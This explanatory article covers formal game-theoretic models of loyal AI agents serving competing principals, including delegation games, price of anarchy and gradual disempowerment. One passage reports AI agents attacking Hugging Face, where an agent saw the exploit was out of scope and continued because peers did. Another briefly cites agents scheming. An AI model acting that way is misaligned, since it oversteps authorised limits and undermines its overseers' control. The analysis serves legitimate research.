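# Formal models of competition among AI agents that each serve their own principal

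## What do these models describe?

Formal models of competition among AI agents are mathematical accounts of what happens when several AI systems act for different people or organisations whose interests conflict. Each system is an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Researchers take the models from game theory (the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), economics, and a branch of AI research that treats helping someone as a mathematical problem. The models assume that every agent is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its own principal wants, whatever the effect on anybody else. Most work on AI safety starts instead from the fear that an AI system will pursue goals of its own.

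In a programme thesis for ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify agreements for their owners. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents that act for human principals to dramatically cut transaction costs, the time and money it takes to find a counterpart, agree terms and enforce them. But agents that faithfully represent different owners can still have conflicting goals.

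### Two people, two loyal agents

Ruth and Omar have closed the bakery they ran together, and they disagree about who owns the £10,000 left in the business account. Each hands the matter to an AI agent. An agent can settle by sending one short statement of the claim and accepting a fair division. Or it can fight by demanding old invoices, commissioning an accountant's report and objecting to everything the other side files, which costs its owner £1,000. If both agents settle, the owners split the money evenly. If both fight, their efforts cancel and the owners still split the money evenly, but each has spent £1,000. If only one fights, its owner gets £8,000 of the account and the other owner gets £2,000.

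A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Here money in hand will do. After costs, in thousands of pounds, the payoffs are:

| | Omar's agent settles | Omar's agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent settles** | Ruth 5, Omar 5 | Ruth 2, Omar 7 |
| **Ruth's agent fights** | Ruth 7, Omar 2 | Ruth 4, Omar 4 |

Ruth's agent does not know what Omar's will do, but fighting brings Ruth more money either way, so a loyal agent fights. She gets £7,000 instead of £5,000 if Omar's agent settles, and £4,000 instead of £2,000 if it fights. Omar's agent does the same sums and fights too, so the owners get £4,000 each when they could have had £5,000 each. Game theorists call a game like this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other.

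Both agents fighting is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. If only Ruth told her agent to relent, her payoff would drop from £4,000 to £2,000. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Mutual fighting is not Pareto-optimal, because both owners prefer mutual settling. The other three outcomes are, including the two where one owner ends with £7,000 and the other with £2,000, so a Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair. Welfare, the sum or average of the principals' payoffs, also ranks these three outcomes. The sum is £10,000 when both settle, £9,000 when one fights and £8,000 when both do. Adding payoffs this way assumes that a pound is worth the same to Ruth as to Omar, which a philosopher might dispute.

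The drop from 10 to 8 comes from an externality, an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not count. Whatever Omar's agent does, Ruth gains £2,000 and Omar loses £3,000 when her agent switches from settling to fighting. Her agent counts only the £2,000, because Ruth did not ask it to look after Omar's money. The agent has not malfunctioned, since Ruth would approve of every step if she read its log, and secretly settling would have cost her £2,000.

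The result depends on how much Ruth cares about Omar and on what fighting costs. Suppose she counts each pound he loses as some fraction of a pound of her own. Once that fraction passes two-thirds, his £3,000 loss outweighs her £2,000 gain, and an agent loyal to her settles. Fighting raises a side's takings by £3,000 whatever the other side does, so it pays whenever it costs less than that. With human lawyers at £4,000 each, both sides would have settled and kept £5,000. Agents that do the same work for £1,000 make fighting worthwhile for each side, so both fight and both owners end up poorer.

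A binding contract to settle, if Ruth and Omar could sign one, would also leave each of them £1,000 better off. Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, hopes for this kind of solution in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal if bargaining were cheap enough. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either takes another route or pays the residents a fee for the harm it still causes.

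Krier describes the gain as a correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their moves on shared signals and contracts. Ruth and Omar can get this gain only through a contract, because without one, fighting is the better reply whatever the signal and whatever the other agent does. The optimistic case therefore depends on enforcing contracts, for which Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems. Krier also concedes a harder problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu raised: people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

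Many externalities fall on people who have no agent in the game. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates this in small simulated grid worlds, where an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant can take control away from the bystander without malicious intent. How often this happened varied greatly with the objective the researchers gave the assistant, even in the same layout, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. That last finding is mildly encouraging, but it comes from a toy environment with one assistant and no rival.

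### The contrast with disloyal agents

Standard principal-agent theory in economics uses the same vocabulary but addresses a different problem, in which the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see the agent's effort or knowledge. Suppose Ruth hires a human lawyer for another claim. Working hard would cost the lawyer the equivalent of £300 and raise the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but Ruth sees only the verdict. She can offer a bonus for a win but cannot fine the lawyer for a loss. Hard work raises the lawyer's chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £1,000 to make the effort worthwhile. The lawyer then expects £800 for work that Ruth could have bought for £300 if she had been able to observe it. The extra £500 is an agency rent, the surplus an agent keeps because the principal cannot monitor it.

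Much of the concern about AI fits this frame. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents have information their principals lack and goals that differ from theirs, which are the conditions for agency loss in economics, and that the comparison helps explain why such agents scheme. The bakery quarrel involves no agency loss. Ruth's agent hides nothing from her and keeps nothing for itself, but she still loses £1,000 because of a conflict between her and Omar that neither agent created.

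These models assume that agents are perfectly loyal, which today's systems are not. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, saw its peers doing it anyway, and carried on. Theorists still assume loyalty in order to isolate the problems that would remain if engineers solved the technical one. Großmann's general claim is that "alignment does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective. The experiments behind this claim support it less strongly than the arithmetic above because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of them first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

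### Where the question came from

Interest in loyal but competing agents owes much to an argument about how people might lose control of their own societies. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in January 2025, called this danger gradual disempowerment and contrasted it with the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, that need shrinks, and people lose the leverage that came with it. They may still vote and choose what to buy, but with less influence. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could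 lose control even if every AI does exactly what it is told.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argued that giving everyone a personal AI representative would help at the margin but would not be enough, because corporations and states also have goals. Kulveit and colleagues had earlier listed AI delegates for ordinary people among their mitigations. As an illustration, Kulveit splits agency in the world into roughly 60% for humans, 20% for corporations and 20% for states. If people get loyal AI agents, corporations and states will presumably get them too, and better ones, since they can spend more on computation.

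Suppose individuals, corporations and states start with weights of 60, 20 and 20, and AI doubles what individuals can do and quadruples what corporations and states can do. The weights become 120, 80 and 80, so individuals' share falls from 60% to about 43%, even though each person can do twice as much as before. The multipliers for AI's effect are invented, and if they were equal the shares would not change.

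Kulveit gives two reasons to expect contests between AI agents to be unequal. First, when someone sues a big company today, both sides think with human brains, so an individual can still outsmart the company's better legal team. If the contest becomes a cheap model against a top model running at full expense, Kulveit expects the cheap one to lose. Second, even if every agent is equally clever, a corporation's agents share one goal and can pool information freely, while a million personal agents serve a million different people and may struggle to act together. Kulveit therefore favours an institutional remedy, "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Kulveit acknowledges that there is no settled theory of how differences in cognitive power change the equilibria that parties can reach, and that ACS, Kulveit's research group, had to cut its experiments on bargaining between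 AIs to almost nothing for lack of funding.

In the comments under Kulveit's post, one reader objected that personal agents whose owners share values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do, so companies would not hold all the coordinating power. The most searching objection came from another reader, who asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. If a company's owners and board members each have a loyal and competent AI adviser, the advisers will warn them before they vote away their own control, and self-interest should make them listen.

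This is a good reply for losses that an owner can prevent by acting alone or by winning a vote. It does not cover losses like those in the bakery quarrel, where Ruth's adviser can foresee the bad ending and still recommend fighting. A board may learn from its advisers that an industry-wide race to remove people from decisions will end badly, but that dropping out alone would be worse. How much that matters depends on how far keeping people in charge sets a firm back. A firm that gives up 10% of its resources once remains at 90% of its rival's size, while a firm that falls behind by 2% every year is at about 36% after fifty years. The reply also protects only those who own shares or hold office. Another commenter pointed out that in a free-for-all the wealthy can afford smarter, faster and more numerous AIs, and proposed instead a government-run system in which every citizen gets an equally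 powerful representative and the representatives debate like an enormous parliament.

### The models, and what "influence" means

Several families of models each describe part of this dispute. In delegation games, agents play on behalf of principals who value the outcomes, and the models separate harm caused by disloyal agents from harm caused by conflict between principals. The price of anarchy is a ratio that compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome (for Ruth and Omar, 10 against 8, or 1.25). In strategic delegation, a principal deliberately gives an agent an objective different from the principal's own to change how rivals behave. In a contest, parties spend effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get their effort back. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses what evidence a rational receiver will see, and economists have extended this to senders on opposing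 sides. An assistance game models an AI that helps a person whose goals it must infer, and it is much harder to analyse when the AI helps more than one person. Long-run models track how much people keep as AI systems grow more capable. For instance, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives conditions under which competition among AIs raises the human share.

Several of these models bear on influence, meaning how far what people want and do changes what happens. The test is to change what a person wants, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. A person can have a high payoff without influence. One of Kulveit's commenters thought that a good future for people might resemble the life of a well-kept pet, which is comfortable but decides almost nothing. Having a loyal agent doesn't guarantee influence either. If Omar's agent were so much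 stronger that Ruth got £2,000 whatever her own agent tried, she would have no influence over the division of the money, even if her agent were perfectly faithful.

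## Can every agent be loyal and the outcome still be bad?

Ruth's and Omar's agents were loyal and competent, but together they still cost their owners £2,000. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that losses can be far worse. In some games, perfectly loyal and competent agents lose almost everything their principals could have had.

A delegation game consists of two games over the same actions. The payoffs in the agents' game describe what each agent is trying to achieve, and those in the principals' game describe what the same outcomes are worth to the principals, who do not act. Using two sets of payoffs makes it possible to separate problems of control, where an agent does not do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. Either problem can come from alignment (the players want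 different things) or capability (they are not good enough at getting what they want), so the model has four measures.

### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront. If both cars pick the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers, here called Ines and Paul, have their own preferences.

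| Ines's car | Paul's car | Cars' payoffs (Ines's, Paul's) | Passengers' payoffs (Ines, Paul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| motorway | beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beachfront | motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other car is there and 6 rather than 0 if it is not. So both take the motorway, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and their average payoff is 3. The best possible average, which the paper calls the maximal welfare, is 4, with one car on each road. The paper also defines an ideal welfare of 6, the average if both cars could get their favourite outcome. This is impossible because they cannot each be alone on the motorway.

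The passengers also do worse than they could, for a different reason. Ines would rather drive by the sea, and her car ignores this. With both cars on the motorway, she gets 2 and Paul gets 3. If her car had taken the beachfront, she would have got 4 and Paul 6, the best outcome in the table for both.

Loyal cars would probably fix this, but might not. Suppose each car adopts its own passenger's payoffs. Ines taking the road by the sea and Paul taking the motorway is then an equilibrium. The reverse, which gives each passenger only 3, is also an equilibrium because neither car can do better by changing road alone. The cars need some way to coordinate even though their passengers agree about the best outcome.

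### The four measures

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. The raw numbers will not do, because doubling someone's payoffs or adding ten to all of them leaves every preference unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore standardise each list of payoffs by subtracting a central value and dividing by the size of what remains. For the cars they subtract the midpoint, which is 3 for everybody, and divide by the largest number left, ignoring minus signs. Reading down the table, Ines's car then has 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, while Ines has −1, 0, 1 and 0. If *a* stands for the agent's standardised payoffs, *p* for the principal's, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a list of numbers, then

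individual alignment = 1 − ½ ‖*p* − *a*‖

The widest gap between Ines and her car is 4/3, so the car's individual alignment is 1/3. The widest gap between Paul and his car is 1/3, so his car's alignment is 5/6. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. Using the widest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give 0 to preferences that are not quite opposite. The paper's formal results therefore use measures of size without this flaw, such as Euclidean distance.

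Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent gets, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff obtained − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

If Paul's car is on the motorway, Ines's car can get anything from 2 to 3. Choosing its road by tossing a coin would give it 2.5 on average, which is a capability of 0.5.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. It compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about total welfare:

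collective alignment = 1 − Σ *s* ‖*g* − *a*‖

Standardising divides each agent's payoffs by a number called the agent's strength, and *s* is the agent's share of the total strength. The imaginary agent's payoffs, *g*, are the *s*-weighted average of the agents' standardised payoffs. The two cars are equally strong, so *g* is a plain average, with values 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's standardised payoffs are 2/3 away from *g*, and the cars' collective alignment is 1/3.

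Collective capability measures how well the agents overcome their differences. Let W\* be the best available average payoff and W₀ the average in the worst equilibrium between perfectly capable agents, a comparison borrowed from the price of anarchy. Let Wₑ be the lowest average that agents of limited capability can fall to when they do not cooperate. Agents with collective capability CC get an average payoff of at least

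Wₑ + CC × (W\* − W₀)

The definition allows them to do this by any means, including contracts, messages, norms and institutions. For the cars, W₀ is 3 and W\* is 4. The paper assumes individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, which leave Wₑ at 3, and a collective capability of 0.5, so the cars average at least 3.5. If they average exactly 3.5, the passengers' average can be as low as 2.75 or as high as about 4.56 out of 5, depending on which car gives way more often.

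Sourbut and colleagues prove that each of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. But their proof varies collective alignment by changing the principals' payoffs along with the agents'. If the principals' payoffs are fixed and in conflict, perfectly loyal agents have the same conflict, and removing it from the agents' game makes at least one agent less loyal.

### How a tiny temptation loses almost everything

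The central result concerns a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent has the same payoffs as its principal, so individual alignment is 1, and always plays its best reply, so individual capability is 1. Let *e* be a small positive number.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 − *e*, 1 − *e* | 0, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 0 | *e*, *e* |

An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains *e* for its principal whatever the other does, since the principal gets 1 instead of 1 − *e* if the other cooperates and *e* instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each principal *e*. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 1 − *e*, so each loses 1 − 2*e*. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so this is also the loss as a share of the whole range. The share is 98% when *e* is 0.01 and approaches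 100% as *e* shrinks toward 0. The loss was smaller in the bakery quarrel, where each owner lost £1,000 out of a range of £5,000, or 20%.

The loss grows as the gain from defecting shrinks. When *e* is 0.01, an agent defects for a gain of 0.01, and the other principal loses 0.99. Making the agents more loyal or more competent would not help, because they are already perfectly loyal and competent.

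A second lemma shows that conflict between the principals is not the full explanation for the bad outcome, even though collective alignment in this game is only about 0.29 on Euclidean distance. It uses the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100. If the claims match, the airline pays each owner that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower claim, adding £2 for the lower claimant and deducting £1 from the higher. The travellers want almost the same thing, because their payments never differ by more than £3 and both would be happy with £100 each.

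But if both claim £100, an agent that claims £99 instead gets £101. If both claim £99, an agent that claims £98 gets £100, and the same incentive to undercut continues at lower claims until both claim £1, which is the only equilibrium. Each traveller loses £99 out of a range of £101, again 98%, although their collective alignment is about 0.94. As the highest permitted claim rises, both collective alignment and the share lost approach 1. Collective alignment averages over all outcomes, whereas the equilibrium depends on small differences between neighbouring claims.

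### What perfect cooperation leaves open

Suppose the agents also cooperate perfectly and always reach the highest total of their own payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues could prove only that the outcome is then Pareto-optimal. This does not guarantee the highest total for the principals, which they had expected such cooperation to secure.

The reason is that alignment compares preferences and ignores scale. If Ruth's agent has payoffs twice as large as hers, it values £5,000 at 10 instead of 5, but it still ranks every outcome as she does, so its individual alignment is 1. When both agents settle, their payoffs now add up to 10 + 5 = 15. When Ruth's fights and Omar's settles, they add up to 14 + 2 = 16, the highest total available. Perfectly cooperative agents would choose that outcome, giving Ruth £7,000 and Omar £2,000.

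Omar would have got £4,000 if the agents had not cooperated. The paper informally describes cooperation as mutual gain, but its formula for collective capability counts only the total and does not require each party to gain. In practice the scales stand for whatever weights the agents use when they compromise, and the paper suggests these could come from principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, "whether or not they are fair". If the ratio between principal's and agent's strength is the same for everyone, the outcome with the highest total for the agents also has the highest total for the principals. The paper calls this calibration.

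### The bound on the principals' loss

A theorem combines these sources of loss. For *n* principals, the gap between their best possible average payoff and the one they get is at most

(4K/*n*) Σ P(1 − IA) + *r* × [(W₀ − Wₑ) + (1 − CC)(W\* − W₀)] + R

The sum on the left is the damage from disloyalty. IA is each agent's individual alignment, and P is the strength of its principal's payoffs, so a disloyal agent does more damage when its principal has more at stake. The constant K depends on how one measures size and equals 1 under the widest-gap rule.

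The terms in the square brackets measure the agents' own failures, and *r* converts them into the principals' units. W₀ − Wₑ is the welfare lost to individual mistakes, which can be large even when the mistakes are small. Suppose two agents each choose among three options. If both pick A, each gets 1. If an agent's partner picks B, then A gives the agent 0.02, B gives 0.019 and C gives 0. Against any other choice by the partner, A is the best reply and B and C give 0. When both pick B, each gets 95% of the most it could have got given the other's choice, but they end up with 0.019 each instead of 1. The other term, (1 − CC)(W\* − W₀), is the welfare lost by failing to cooperate. R covers miscalibration, and is zero if the ratio of the principal's strength to the agent's is the same for every pair or if all the agents have the same preferences.

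For the bakery, every term is zero except failure to cooperate, which is 5 − 4 = 1. The bound is £1,000 per owner, exactly what they lost. For the cars, with no cooperation and *r* set to 1, disloyalty contributes 2.33, failure to cooperate 1 and miscalibration 0.33, for a total of 3.67. The passengers actually lose 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The bound is correct but useless here, because even the worst outcome in the table, with both cars on the beachfront, would lose them only 3.5.

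A separate bound for collective alignment limits how far the best available average can fall short of the ideal. For the cars, this bound is 2, and the actual gap is 6 − 4 = 2.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general "both necessary and sufficient" for good outcomes. But loyal agents have perfect collective alignment only if their principals want the same things. If the principals disagree, the outcome still depends on calibration, even when loyalty, competence and cooperation are perfect. Solving all four problems is also necessary only to guarantee a good outcome. If both bakery agents cared about the owners' combined money, for example, their individual alignment would be only about 0.37, but they would settle and each owner would get £5,000 instead of £4,000. If only Ruth's agent were like that, she would get £2,000, so she has no reason to choose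 such an agent on her own unless her choice can change what Omar's agent does.

### The simulations

To illustrate the theorem, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when the other measures were high. In games with up to 1,000 outcomes the pattern held, but the bounds were looser. Further simulations confirmed that principals can lose through miscalibration alone.

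The simulation program drew payoffs at random, listed the combinations of actions that fitted the chosen capabilities, and averaged the results, without using any AI system. The simulations therefore show how the formulas behave in typical random games, but they are not evidence about how real AI agents behave.

To apply the measures to real agents, one would have to estimate them from observed play. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate if one knows the payoffs. Capability is harder, because the agents may never reach the better and worse outcomes needed for comparison. The paper's method for estimating capability requires watching the agents both alone and together, and yields only an upper limit. If the cars' average payoff varied between 3.5 and 4, the method would put their collective capability at no more than 0.875, though the true figure could be 0.5. In tests on 100 random games of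 various sizes, the estimates of alignment were much more accurate than those of capability.

### What the model leaves out

The model pairs principals and agents one to one. Real systems often answer to several people at once, such as a user, the company that deploys the system and others it affects. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned, because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others. Individual alignment is undefined for such a system until someone decides whose payoffs to compare it with.

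Principals in the model also delegate everything. Ruth cannot telephone Omar, overrule her agent halfway through or replace it, though any of these might end the quarrel. The model doesn't cover how principals respond to each other's choice of agent either. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different owners, because no single person has the authority to decide when two such agents disagree. It calls for every consequential action to be attributable across organisations, so that each principal can check afterwards who decided what. Such records might help agents keep agreements, which would raise their collective capability, but the delegation model takes collective capability as given.

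The games are also one-shot, meaning the agents choose once, at the same time. A single table can represent a longer relationship if each row is a complete plan for every situation that might arise, but the table soon becomes unmanageable. If Ruth's and Omar's agents met three times and remembered what had happened, a full plan would need a move for 21 situations, and each agent would have about two million plans to choose from. Sourbut and colleagues suggest Markov games, in which play moves between states over time, as an extension. This extension matters for their most pessimistic result, because agents that expect to meet again can punish defection later, and the prospect of punishment can easily outweigh a temptation of 0.01.

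## How large can the loss from separate loyal agents be?

Ruth and Omar lost a fifth of the money they could have kept, while the principals in Sourbut and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma lost almost everything. Computer scientists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, a ratio that equals 1 when nothing is lost. For payoffs, it is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. For costs such as delay, it is the cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

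Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", to ask how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly. In the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) explain that earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which players may need some coordination to reach. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to measure the loss when players have no coordination. The older comparison is now called the price of stability, a term Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues use in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*.

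The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ. If Ines's and Paul's cars are loyal, one equilibrium gives the passengers an average of 5, the best available, and the other gives them 3. The price of anarchy is therefore 5/3 and the price of stability is 1. The bakery quarrel has only one equilibrium, so both are 1.25.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a town by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The short road's time rises in proportion to its traffic, from zero when empty to an hour when everyone uses it. Each driver has a loyal agent that picks the road.

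The short road never takes longer than an hour, so every agent picks it and every journey takes an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, their journeys would still take an hour, but the other half would arrive in 30 minutes. Let *x* be the share of drivers on the short road. The average journey in hours is then

(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

which is lowest at *x* = ½, where it equals ¾. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. The loss comes from an externality, the delay that each car on the short road causes the others.

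The ratio grows if congestion sets in more abruptly. Suppose the short road takes *x* to the power *p* hours, so that with a high *p* the road flows freely until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour, but fewer drivers would have to stay away to make it fast for the rest.

| Power *p* | Share who should take the wide road | Best average journey | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
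| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 4 | 33% | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
| 10 | 21% | 17 minutes | 3.51 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 3.3 minutes | 18.3 |

The ratio has no upper limit as *p* rises.

### Bounds for whole classes of games

If travel times increase linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any road network. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) note in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* that Pigou's two-road network reaches this limit. With a few large users instead of many small ones, the limit rises to 5/2. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves both limits and shows that neither can be lowered.

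Suppose three delivery vans each have a choice of two routes, and each street takes as many minutes to drive as there are vans on it. If each van chooses the route that is fastest for itself, given the others' choices, their total travel time can be 5/2 times the lowest possible total.

| Van | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

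If all three take their short routes, no two vans share a street and each journey takes 2 minutes. If all three take their long routes, each A street carries two vans and each B street one, so each journey takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. The long routes are still an equilibrium, because no van can shorten its journey by switching alone. If van 1 switched to its short route, it would share A1 with two other vans and B1 with one, and its journey would still take 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. The three journeys total 15 minutes in this equilibrium, compared with 6 on the short routes.

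A different bound applies to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders offer less than the item is worth to them, since paying full value would leave them no profit. A bidder that expects weaker competition bids even further below its value, so the bidder with the higher value can lose. Suppose one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything up to £100 and the other's anything up to £200. In equilibrium, the first bids about £55 if its value is £90, and the second bids about £49 if its value is £120, so the first wins even though it values the item £30 less.

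*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) bounds this loss without computing the equilibrium. A bidder could always offer half its value. It would then either win and keep the other half as profit, or lose to a bid at least that high. For the bidder with the highest value, the profit from this offer plus the winning price is therefore at least half its value. In equilibrium, each bidder earns at least as much on average as this offer would bring. Welfare is the bidders' profits plus the price, so it is at least half the maximum on average. Applying the same argument to a randomised offer raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2% of the maximum, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of at most about 1.58.

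### Why the bounds also cover learners

Many proofs of this kind follow one pattern, which Roughgarden (2015) calls smoothness in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. In the van example, no van in equilibrium would gain by switching alone to its route in the best arrangement. The equilibrium total (15 minutes) is therefore no more than the sum of the times each van would take if it alone switched (5 + 5 + 5).

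The next step limits that sum. Take a street that *y* vans use in the best arrangement and *z* vans use now. A van that switches to it alone finds at most *z* + 1 vans there, itself included, and for all whole numbers

*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*²

Adding this over the streets shows that the lone switchers' total is at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the current one. For the vans this bound is exact, at 10 + 5 = 15. The current total is therefore also within this bound, so two-thirds of it is at most 5/3 of the best total, and the ratio of current to best is at most 5/2. In general, if the two fractions are λ and μ, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

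The proof uses the equilibrium only once, for the fact that no van would gain by switching to one particular route. Agents that learn by trial and error can meet this condition without settling into an equilibrium. In the long run, simple learning programs have no regret, meaning that an agent's average cost over many rounds is no higher than if it had repeated the best single choice every time. The rest of the argument holds for any arrangement of routes, so the learners' average cost over time is also at most 5/2 times the best possible. Roughgarden and his co-authors extend the auction guarantee to such learners in the same way.

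The guarantee weakens gradually if agents make mistakes. If each van might be spending up to 10% more than it would after switching, Roughgarden's formula raises the limit from 2.5 to about 2.9. The method does not work for some games, such as those where players build a network link by link, because one player's switch can cut the network in two, which has unlimited cost.

### An auction market for AI agents

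*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of answering. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt, and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality.

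The general guarantee for such a market is 63.2%, but Trivedi and colleagues prove better ones for markets with close competitors. Suppose the best agent's value for a prompt is £1 on average, and at least two agents always value it at 50p or more. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at 50p or above, so the winner's value is at least 50p. The general guarantee applies to the other 50p, so the total is 0.5 + 0.632 × 0.5, or about 82%. The guarantee depends on how reliable the competition is. If the strong agents reach 90% of the average best value on only 90% of prompts, two of them guarantee no more than 63%, while four guarantee 74% and sixteen guarantee 84%. If the agents' values are independent of one another, the guarantee is 86.5% even without close competitors, and it stays near that if they are almost independent.

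The researchers simulated an auction among 110 language models, using scored answers to more than 30,000 test questions. Welfare was 99.2% of the maximum in a typical equilibrium and 98.8% in one they chose to be bad, while their theorem guaranteed 79.9%. Smaller markets lost more if one model stood out. A market with one strong general model and three weak or specialised ones lost 5.1% of welfare in the bad equilibrium, while a comparable market with two general models lost 0.8%. A program computed the bidding strategies, so these results describe equilibria and not the behaviour of AI agents that choose their own bids.

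### Rules and loyalty

The agents are equally loyal in all these examples, yet the price of anarchy ranges from almost 1 to arbitrarily large values. Payment rules alone can change it. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives an upper bound of 1.58 for first-price auctions and 2 for all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay. On Pigou's roads, if drivers on the short road pay a toll that they consider equivalent to half an hour, loyal agents will split evenly between the roads and the average journey will fall to 45 minutes. Christodoulou and Mehlhorn's group showed that deliberately slowing some roads can bring the worst case below 4/3, even when the added delay is counted as a loss.

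A small change can also cause a large loss. In *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026), people choose between two neighbourhoods that are most pleasant when half full. If the two are identical, people spread out evenly and everyone gets a payoff of 1. If one is made slightly nicer, people move there one after another, each for a small gain, until everyone lives in the same overcrowded place. When the improvement is worth 0.02, everyone's payoff falls to 0.02 and the price of anarchy is about 50. Spending a similar amount on the other neighbourhood restores the even split.

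These models show that even if we know agents are perfectly loyal, we can't tell much about how large the loss will be, but because they never vary loyalty, they don't show that it is unimportant. The loss also depends on what Sourbut and colleagues call collective capability, meaning how well agents overcome their differences, whereas the price of anarchy is calculated for agents that cannot make any deals.

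### Do players reach the worst equilibrium?

The worst case may be a poor forecast, and congestion games offer some support for this view. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that whenever such a game reaches the highest price of anarchy for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best arrangement. The vans are in this position. Van 1 loses nothing by taking its short route. Once it does, van 2 saves 2 minutes by following, and van 3 then saves 4, which brings all three to the best outcome.

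But Pigou's roads, the prisoner's dilemma and the lopsided neighbourhoods each have only one equilibrium, so players cannot reach a better one. Trivedi and colleagues note that the auction guarantees cannot be improved even for the best equilibrium.

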